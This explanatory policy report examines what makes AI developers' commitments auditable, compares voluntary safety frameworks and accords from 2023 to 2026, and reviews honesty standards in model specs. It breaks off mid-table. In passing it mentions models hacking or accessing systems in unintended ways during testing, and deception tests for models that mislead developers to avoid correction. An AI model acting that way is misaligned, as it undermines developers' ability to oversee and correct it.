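# Published, auditable commitments by AI developers: what they require, how they are checked, and how they compare with voluntary frameworks

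## What makes a commitment auditable?

AI developers publish many promises about their systems. Some concern how a model should treat its users, such as not deceiving them or flattering them to keep them talking. Others concern what the company will disclose about the model, which dangers it will test for before release, and who inside the company is responsible for the results. These promises appear in several kinds of document. A model spec describes how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes one under that name, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a developer tests for, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do at given levels of risk. Governments, standards bodies and consumer groups have written their own lists of requirements. No single standard in use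 at the leading developers appears to cover honesty, engagement, disclosure and company governance together, so the requirements are spread across separate documents, some of them only drafts or proposals.

A commitment is auditable if it is published and specific enough that an outsider with suitable access can determine whether the company kept it. A voluntary framework is a set of safety or responsible-development promises that a company adopts without a legal duty to do so. Many of these promises have no legal force, but they can still be auditable. Legal duties can also be too vague to audit.

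In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) noted that researchers and technology companies had widely adopted ethics principles, but the principles were non-binding, it was often unclear what actions followed from them, and outsiders could not easily judge whether a developer lived up to them. They asked developers to make "verifiable claims" instead, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and for which people can bring evidence. They compared this to air travel, where passengers trust the laws, technologies and institutions behind airline safety rather than the manufacturer's publicity. They also conceded that not every important claim can be verified, and claims about honesty are a good example.

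### Principles, standards, audits and certificates

A principle names a value or an aim, such as "we put users first". A commitment is someone's promise to do or avoid something. A document often contains both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec as a deliberate mix of several kinds of guidance, including high-level intent and public commitments. An auditor therefore has to assess such a document sentence by sentence.

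A standard sets out requirements for common and repeated use, normally after a recognised body has approved them by consensus. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) use a water pipe to illustrate the main choice in writing a standard, which is whether to specify performance or design. A performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, and lets the manufacturer choose the material. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, even if steel would work better. They recommend performance standards where possible because these leave room for new methods. For AI, the equivalent choice is between limiting how often a model misleads people and prescribing how the developer must train it.

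*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between "evaluation" and "audit", which people often use interchangeably. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification is the narrower task of confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records and claims by a qualified party, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, adds that the requirements must exist before the audit starts. For example, a laboratory that finds a chatbot makes false statements in 0.8% of conversations has done an evaluation, but the figure is neither a pass nor a fail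 until somebody has set a limit. An auditor compares the figure with the limit and also examines how the laboratory arrived at it.

A certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product or organisation meets a named standard. When the supplier makes the same statement about its own product, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Carnahan and Phelps describe declarations as usual where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties or recall arrangements can deal with a failure.

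Checks also differ in who does them. In a first-party check, the company checks itself. In a second-party check, the checker is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser or a consumer group. In a third-party check, the checker is independent of the company and has no such interest. Hiring an outside firm does not by itself make a check third-party, because under the ISO/IEC definitions an internal audit by a consultant who acts for the company and under its control is still first-party.

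### The seven parts

Accountants have standards for deciding which promises they should agree to check. PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a rule of the US body that oversees company auditors, applies when an accountant reports on a matter for which someone else is responsible, such as corporate governance or compliance with a policy. The criteria for judging the matter must be objective, measurable, complete and relevant. They are measurable if competent people who apply them ordinarily get similar results. If the criteria are too vague to allow this, the accountant should decline the work. The international counterpart, IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, has a similar list and rules out vague descriptions of expectations. It also makes access to evidence a condition of taking the work.

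Neither body wrote its rule for AI companies, but the reasoning applies to them too. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the promises that companies made to the US government in 2023. They had to write 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own because the text gave no definite criteria for judging whether a promise had been kept. They recommend that a commitment state its goal, the evidence that would suffice, the companies it applies to and a way for the public to verify it.

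The following list combines these requirements. It is an analytical tool for comparing documents, and no standards body has issued it. An auditable commitment settles:

1. who owes it;
2. which systems it covers;
3. what that party must do or avoid;
4. the threshold between keeping the promise and breaking it;
5. the evidence the party must keep;
6. who checks, and with what access;
7. what follows a breach, and what follows a change to the text.

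Companies tend to leave the later items unspecified. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found that developers' newly updated safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Companies' commitments to outside checks can differ widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported that G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, promised annual external audits of compliance, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI said only that they might involve outside experts. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, not of whether the procedures worked.

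That limit reflects the distinction between compliance and adequacy in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). A compliance review checks whether the company did what its text requires, while an adequacy review assesses whether the text and its implementation are good enough for the risk. The seven parts make compliance checkable, but a company can supply all seven for an inadequate commitment.

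### Rewriting a promise about honesty

The sentence "Our assistant is honest with users" sets no threshold and names no one to check it, and two careful readers could disagree about whether a given reply breaks it. The table rewrites it for an invented company. The second column, read from top to bottom, gives the complete clause.

| Part | Wording | What an outsider can now check | What the clause leaves out |
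|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Example AI Ltd promises that | Which company must answer | Other firms that build products on its model |
| Systems | its consumer assistant, in every version on its website and phone apps, | Whether a given conversation counts | Business products and models in internal use |
| Act | will not tell a user that it has done something which the system's logs show it did not do, or state as fact something that contradicts a document the user supplied. | Whether a given reply breaks the promise | Flattery, misleading omissions, false statements about the wider world |
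| Threshold | In each quarter, fewer than 1% of conversations involving a tool or a document will contain such a statement. The company passes if a random sample of 2,000 has 12 or fewer. | Whether the quarter was a pass or a fail | Single violations, however harmful, in a quarter that passes |
| Evidence | The company keeps the sampled conversations, logs, model versions, rating guide and raters' marks for three years. | Whether the result follows from the records | Conversations outside the sample |
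| Checker | An assessor outside the company's control, with access to all eligible conversations and logs, draws the sample, has two people rate each conversation, and publishes the result. | Whether someone other than the company reached the result | Whether 1% was a sensible limit |
| Breach and change | After a fail, the company publishes a correction plan within 30 days, and withdraws the assistant if the next quarter fails too. It announces changes to this clause 30 days ahead, and they apply only to later quarters. | Whether the company acted in time, and which text was in force | Compensation for the users whom the assistant misled |

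The act is the hardest part to write. Ordinary honesty depends on what a speaker believes, and an auditor cannot readily observe what a model believes, if "believes" is even the right word. The clause therefore refers to a mismatch between a reply and a record instead. If the assistant reports that it ran a calculation and the logs contain no calculation, it has breached the clause. The half about documents needs more judgement and uses two raters, because raters may disagree about whether a loose paraphrase contradicts its source. If they often disagree, the rating guide needs revising before anybody draws conclusions about the assistant.

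Other definitions would be just as legitimate. The PCAOB rule gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might define by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. Both can be suitable criteria, even though they can lead to different conclusions about the same company.

The limit is 12 violations in a sample of 2,000, rather than 20 (1% of the sample), because samples vary by chance. If the assistant's true rate were exactly 1%, which breaks the promise, a random sample of 2,000 would contain 20 or fewer violations about 56% of the time, so a limit of 20 would usually pass it. With a limit of 12, the same assistant passes only about 4% of the time. However, an assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, well inside the promise, still fails about one time in five. A bigger sample reduces both kinds of error. A sample of 100 would be nearly useless, because 37% of such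 samples would show no violations for an assistant with a true rate of 1%. A clause that promises only "a violation rate below 1%" leaves all this open, including whether the 1% refers to the sample or to every conversation.

The choice of conversations also matters. If the sample included small talk, where the assistant has no tool or document to misreport, the rate would fall even if the assistant had not improved. Because the 1% limit is a share, the company could have ten million eligible conversations a quarter and keep its promise while up to 100,000 of them contained a false report. A false claim to have saved a file also counts the same as a false claim to have checked a drug dose, so a better clause would probably set a separate, much lower limit for dangerous cases.

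The last column lists real losses. Carnahan and Phelps warn against this kind of gap. In their example, a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element does not show that the pot is safe. Similarly, Example AI could pass every quarter with an assistant that praises bad business plans and leaves out inconvenient facts, then advertise the result as proof of honesty. The remedy is to add clauses for the missing behaviours and keep the broad principle to state their purpose. A precise commitment can also promise very little. In the auditing paper, Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only that it "thought about safety" before deployment. Verifying that claim would have limited value, and they want auditors to apply outside standards and good practice as well as the company's own words.

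### Public criteria, confidential evidence

An auditable commitment requires more than a published clause and published results. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* calls for developers to describe how they make their models follow the published spec and to report how far the models do. These reports would supply numbers that the spec alone lacks. But a reader who sees "0.4% of conversations" on a company's website cannot tell who drew the sample, what the raters counted, or whether the company left an earlier, worse result unpublished.

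Publishing everything would not solve this either. Brundage and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The main evidence on the honesty clause is other people's conversations, which the company should not put online, and the details of tests for a weapons clause could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor examine the non-public material and publish a conclusion, rating how much confidence it deserves on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

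An audit of a commitment informs the public only if the criteria are public. Suppose Example AI announces that an independent auditor has confirmed that its assistant meets the company's internal honesty standard, but doesn't publish the standard. The permitted violation rate might be 1% or 20%, and the definition of a violation might exclude nearly everything a user would call a lie. Even if the auditor did careful work, the public would learn almost nothing. In accounting, under the PCAOB rule, if only certain parties have access to the criteria, the accountant should restrict the report to those parties. The IAASB explains that people who rely on a report need the criteria to understand how the auditor measured the subject matter.

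A developer that knows the exact test can train its model to pass it, which is a good reason to keep particular test questions secret and let the assessor draw the sample without notice. This risk does not justify keeping the definition of a violation, the limit or the sampling rule secret, because outsiders need all three to understand what a pass means.

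## What do the voluntary safety frameworks promise?

Since 2023, AI companies have signed several joint safety pledges, usually at a government's invitation, and the largest developers have also published their own safety frameworks. These documents deal mainly with severe risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. They contain much less on how a chatbot should treat the person using it.

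### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments that the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Nine more companies joined over the following year. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what each model could and could not do, prioritise research on harms to society, and build systems that help with large problems such as climate change.

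The promise to publish reports is the easiest of these to check. The companies promised reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope", so when a model comes out, anyone can look for its report and see whether it covers the subjects on the White House's list, such as safety tests and limits on performance. The promise to "prioritize research on societal risks" can't be checked this way, because a company with two people working on the subject could claim to have kept it as easily as a company with two hundred.

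Even the reporting promise covers only models "within scope". The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The text didn't specify who would decide whether a new model qualified, or any penalty for breaking the commitments. Wang and colleagues had to write their own 30 indicators for this text.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, followed in October 2023 with its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Its eleven actions repeat most of the White House list and add several on management and data, such as disclosing governance and risk policies and protecting personal data and intellectual property. One action is to publish transparency reports on "all new significant releases", and outsiders can check whether these reports exist. Another is to "take appropriate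 measures" against risks throughout a system's development, but the code does not specify which measures are appropriate.

The code addresses developers in general rather than named signatories, so outsiders could not tell whether a particular company was committed to anything under it. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, partly addressed this problem with a questionnaire in which companies describe how they apply the code. The OECD publishes the answers, but they are self-reported.

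Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. "Frontier" here means roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The central promise was that each company would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Anyone could check online whether a company had published its framework by then.

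The framework had to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, how the company would keep risks below them, and what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is probably the strongest promise in any of the joint texts, but it is very hard to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has reached them. A company could therefore keep the promise by choosing thresholds that no model is likely to reach.

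### How a company safety framework works

The frameworks that companies wrote for Seoul, and the few that already existed, share a basic procedure. The company tests a model for a dangerous capability, compares the result with a threshold, and applies safeguards if the model has reached it.

The company first picks a harm and works out how a model could contribute to it. For biological weapons, the usual worry is a person with some scientific training who could not make a known pathogen alone but might manage it with an expert to consult. The threshold describes the capability that would make this difference. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two capability levels for each tracked risk. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model with "Critical" capability could create new ones.

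Testing often starts with cheap methods, such as sets of questions about laboratory problems, and moves on to expensive ones, such as trials with volunteers. Testers may use a version of the model that was not trained to refuse dangerous requests, since refusals can hide what it can do. If the results stay well below the threshold, the company goes ahead. Otherwise it needs safeguards first. Some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, prevent misuse, and others stop thieves from copying the model's weights. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needed safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needed them during development.

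Anthropic went through this procedure when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one test, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. According to the system card, a report Anthropic published with the model, those who had the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as the others. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would be acceptable if they scored up to 2.8 times as high, but not if they scored five times as high. Although the result was below 2.8, Anthropic judged that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards.

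That decision was cautious, but the policy left Anthropic a lot of discretion. It stated the threshold in words, and the figures came from Anthropic's own estimates, so a less cautious company could have treated the same 2.5 as a pass.

The safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. OpenAI's 2025 version required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a given filter does that. Another clause, which was easier to check, let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but required it to acknowledge the change publicly. Developers have rewritten these frameworks several times, so anyone checking one needs to know which version was in force.

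California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so publishing one is no longer entirely voluntary. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Breaking a framework is now a legal problem for a developer, but the law lets each company choose its own thresholds, so having a weak framework may not be.

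### The unpublished federal framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which the government could examine frontier models before release. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials met their 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A few days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met at the White House and agreed to the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it.

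The public knows the contents only through press reports and unnamed sources. Nolan describes a scheme in which a developer may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to the finished product as possible. Officials from several parts of the administration review it in high-security environments that log access in detail. Axios reported that the developer's employees would face limits on using the model during this time. Such limits would be unusual, since most earlier proposals did not cover what companies do with their unreleased models.

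The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear not to be covered, including the Chinese models that most worry Washington.

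Anyone with the right dates could check whether the government had kept to the 30-day limit, but "state-of-the-art" can't be checked unless someone defines it. The difference hardly matters to the public, because the criteria are secret. The June order even allows officials to classify the benchmarking process that determines which models count, and gives the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. A customer would therefore learn very little from news that a model had been through federal review. Secrecy may be justified for the tests themselves, but it is harder to see why the list of "trusted partners" who get early access to the models should also be unpublished.

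People who otherwise disagree about regulation object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" made in secret. Smaller and open-source developers also worry that customers may come to prefer closed models with apparent government approval. By September, a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for the framework to be published (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), but the White House had still not released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

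### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The next federal agreement was public. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump had decided that federal agencies should use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and signed an order to that effect the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and Elon Musk for xAI. The document runs to one page and a page of signatures. It sets out four commitments:

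1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This includes cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **Internal checks.** A team inside the company checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
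3. **External assessment.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless.

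The design resembles the way banks organise risk management, with one group running the controls, another checking them, and auditors and a board committee above both. It specifies who does the checking better than the pledges of 2023 did. An outsider with access to company records could establish whether an external auditor and an independent board committee exist. The first commitment, to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of a model, is much vaguer, because it is not obvious how much monitoring would be enough. The clause about hacking is clearer, since a single intrusion would breach it. Before they signed, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of this kind that occurred during testing, but the public may learn of the next one only if the company or its victim reports it.

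Nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers.

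#### The deadlines

The September text gave no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, after the companies met its AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out:

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety monitoring team of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
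| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of the board, which reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The December list names SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, as the sixth company. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding, while Stan calls the pledges still voluntary. "Voluntary" fits better because no one has named a penalty, and LaCasse notes that the consequences of missing a date are unknown.

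The dates make the accord considerably easier to check. Anyone will be able to look for six roadmaps on 1 January 2027. It will also be possible to check whether a company has hired an auditor, although outsiders will need the company or the auditor to confirm it. The last item is weaker than the others, because a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting has kept its word even if the meeting never happens.

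The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, and an audit needs criteria that exist before it starts. An auditor could usefully spend January learning how the company works or helping it see where standards are missing, but could not yet judge whether the company meets the standards. The board committee has a similar problem, since its target date for reviewing compliance is the day the standards are due. The auditors' conclusions have no deadline. Because the standards are "internal", a company could meet all five deadlines without publishing the criteria or the result.

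#### Supporters and critics

In *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026), Zuckerberg gave the fullest account of the accord's purpose. He said the companies wanted to give the American people and their customers confidence that the technology works as intended. "Multiple layers" of auditing would support this, he said, and boards would independently review the auditors' reports. He called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree to.

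The signatories and the administration seem to disagree about what should come next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of alarming safety failures. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as largely settled. Amodei, who has argued for slowing the development of frontier models, stressed that the accord was only "a start".

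Londoño (2026), at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as "in many ways a positive step" and a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but said that other questions in frontier AI governance remain unanswered. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the approach altogether. In remarks to NPR that Duball quotes, he said that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change to the race between developers could reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions.

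The main disagreement is whether a company will act on an auditor's bad news when acting is expensive and nobody outside the company knows. The accord relies on the board to make sure it does. A supporter can point out that directors have their own reputations and legal duties, and that an auditor's written warning is awkward to ignore. Pascal objects that directors answer to a company that is trying to beat its competitors. Requiring publication of the auditors' conclusions would meet part of his objection without creating new liability, but the December deadlines do not include this requirement.

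### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Governments and companies signed another text in Paris on 9 November 2026 that places duties on both. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society signatories, and says the text remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch version of the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and has no civil society signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which all signed the American accord, are on neither.

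The wording also differs. Both versions call for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch version adds "verification". The addition is an improvement, but having two versions makes the document harder to use as a standard, because an auditor would first have to find out which one each company had agreed to.

The declaration has three parts. In the first, the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository for them. In the second, on responsibility, they commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. The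 third covers warnings about serious incidents and includes a commitment by governments to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Developers make several promises of their own in the second part. The easiest to check is to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", which extends to training and to models that the company uses only internally. An assessor with access could ask for a demonstration. The text sets no time limit for a shutdown, so a mechanism that takes a week might pass, but a developer with no mechanism would fail. The promise to support outside evaluation is harder to check, because it applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and should be consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company that allows no outside evaluation could say that none was appropriate, and one that already allows some could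 say that its present practice is enough.

The promise of strict compliance is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. It depends on standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which the declaration does not list. The promise requires very little for now in a country without such rules, and it only repeats a legal duty in a country where the rules are already demanding.

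Microsoft, one of the signatories, soon asked for more than voluntary commitments. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, argues that governments should test the most advanced models before release and that it is time to make this testing mandatory. Microsoft wants companies' own tests and independent assessments to continue alongside it, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows.

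The Dumfries House Principles, also from December 2026, are much broader. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles held at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation drafted them; it is a nonprofit that organises conferences on relations between Britain and America. LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The ten principles aim to protect the environment and ensure that AI serves people, and cover prudence, fairness and human dignity. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, used the occasion to argue for building AI as a tool for science and progress rather than as an autonomous entity that people might lose control to.

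Under the principles, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". An assessor could not check this, because the phrase gives no way to tell an honest design from a dishonest one. The principle that humans remain in control of AI systems comes closest to being checkable. An assessor could test one part of it, such as whether an operator can stop a model, but would have to choose the test. It is also unclear whether the principles bind the companies in any way. They seem to be a statement of aims, from which someone could write commitments later.

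### Honesty, engagement, transparency and governance

None of these frameworks is known to contain a promise about engagement optimisation, which means designing a product to increase how long or how often people use it. The Seoul text rules the subject out almost by design, since it asks for frameworks on severe risks, and a chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking until three in the morning does not fit that description. On the other three subjects the contents vary a good deal:

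| Framework | Honesty | Transparency | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Marks on AI-generated sound and images | Reports on significant new models | Safeguards against insiders who might steal weights |
| G7 code, 2023 | Marks on AI-generated content; labels, where possible, to show that a user is dealing with AI | Reports on significant new releases | Published policies on governance and risk |
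| Seoul, 2024 | None | A published safety framework, and an account of how outsiders take part in assessing risk | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources |
| Company safety frameworks | In some, tests for models that deceive their developers | Test results, often in a system card | Internal procedures for deciding on safeguards and release |
| Federal review, 2026 | None reported | None for the public | Reported limits on staff access during review |
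| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Only as far as "alignment" includes it | A roadmap for safety controls | Internal team, external auditor, board committee |
| Paris, 2026 | Only as far as "misalignment" includes it | Capabilities, limits and known risks; evaluation findings that are not sensitive | Work towards defined responsibilities and independent oversight; reporting lines that protect internal researchers |
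| Dumfries House, 2026 | "Honest" by design | "Transparent" by design | Human control of AI systems |

The entries on honesty cover several different things. A watermark identifies a picture as machine-made, but a chatbot correctly labeled as AI can still give false answers. The deception tests in safety frameworks check whether a model misleads its developers, perhaps to avoid correction, because that could lead to a loss of control. They would not normally catch an assistant that flatters its users. Only the Dumfries House Principles are known to call for honesty in general, and they do so in a single word.

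The pledges have become more definite about governance. In 2024 the companies agreed to assign roles and resources, and by December 2026 six of them had agreed to form a particular team and hire an auditor by a particular day. Nearly all the checkable clauses in these frameworks concern whether something exists, such as a report, a team or a shutdown mechanism. The progress probably came in governance because a company can arrange for such things by a deadline. It is much harder to promise how a model will behave in millions of conversations, and none of the joint pledges sets a numerical limit for that.

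## What do published standards require on honesty?

The joint pledges barely mention honesty, but the documents that developers write about their models' behaviour cover it at length. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out honesty rules for general-purpose assistants. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, has a principle called "Honesty and Non-Manipulation" for AI financial products, such as a chatbot that recommends savings accounts. Under US procurement rules, models that the government buys should also be truthful. The Model Spec, the constitution and the Consumer Reports principle set no limit on how often a model may be dishonest. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, set such a limit in 2025 and released a model that exceeded it about a week later.

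### Five duties

Suppose a bank's AI assistant is discussing a savings account with a monthly fee. If it has the right information and denies the fee, it lies. If it praises the interest rate and leaves out the fee, it misleads by omission, even though every sentence may be true. If it promises that rates will rise, it claims more certainty than anyone can have. If it invents a deadline to hurry the customer, it manipulates them. If the customer sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person and it says yes, it conceals that it is an AI.

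Anthropic has the strictest rule on lying. Its constitution of January 2026 requires that Claude "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with", including with white lies. It also rules out deliberately creating false impressions through selective framing. OpenAI's spec similarly covers intentionally untrue statements and the deliberate withholding of information that would materially change the user's understanding.

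Both developers' rules depend on what the model intends, while Consumer Reports mostly writes about outputs. It says that outputs should be factually correct and that the product should not leave out relevant caveats or soften facts to please the user. An assistant that wrongly says there is no fee because its database is out of date has not lied under either developer's rule, but it has failed the Consumer Reports principle. The Consumer Reports standard is probably more useful to a customer who loses money.

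All three documents call for accurate expressions of uncertainty. OpenAI's spec has ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Consumer Reports adds that a product should not use hedging or false balance to avoid stating a conclusion that the evidence strongly supports.

On manipulation, Anthropic forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and OpenAI forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own. Consumer Reports lists specific tactics, including fabricated urgency, false scarcity and using a customer's financial anxiety to increase sales pressure. An assessor can check a transcript for a fake deadline much more easily than for signs that someone's rational agency was bypassed. But the list covers only influence that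 benefits the company or a third party. Consumer Reports also counts sycophancy as a failure of honesty.

Anthropic's rule on AI status is that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. The Consumer Reports honesty principle has no equivalent rule.

### Who can override the rules

Many people use AI models through another business, such as a bank, which writes the system prompt. Anthropic calls such a business an operator, and OpenAI calls it a developer. A promise about honesty may do little to protect the bank's customers if the bank can override it.

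OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes truthfulness a default that users and developers can override only with explicit instructions. A user can ask for a speech arguing that the Earth is flat, but a user who only seems to believe it should still get the facts. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to, though they must follow its usage policies. A bank's customers therefore can't assume that OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT also covers the bank's assistant.

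Anthropic's constitution lets operators give Claude another name and personality and tell it to keep their instructions confidential, but they cannot have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks or manipulate users against their interests. Users can set up role-play because the constitution's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions.

The Consumer Reports principle applies to the finished product, so a bank cannot use its own system prompt as an excuse for a misleading assistant. The assistant also should not change a correct answer just because a customer repeats the question more insistently.

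OpenAI describes its spec as a target for its models' behaviour, usually zero to three months ahead of the present, and acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it. A lie from ChatGPT therefore shows that the model falls short of the spec, but does not break any promise about how often that happens. Researchers can still measure how well models follow their specs, as *SpecEval* (2025) did for 16 models.

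### How to test each duty

Accuracy is the simplest property to test, because an assessor only has to compare the reply with the facts. If an account has a fee and the assistant denies it, the reply is wrong, whatever the model believed. To test for lying, the assessor must also compare the reply with what the model believes. A model that never learned about the fee is mistaken rather than lying when it denies the fee, and a model trying to deceive could tell the truth by accident. A test that counted every false statement as a lie would make an ignorant model look dishonest, possibly more so than a knowledgeable model that occasionally lies.

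| Duty | One way to test it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Not lying | Compare the model's answer under pressure with its answer when it has no reason to lie | The second answer may not reveal what the model believes |
| Not misleading by selection | Have experts list the facts a customer needs, then check which ones the reply omits | Experts may disagree about which facts matter |
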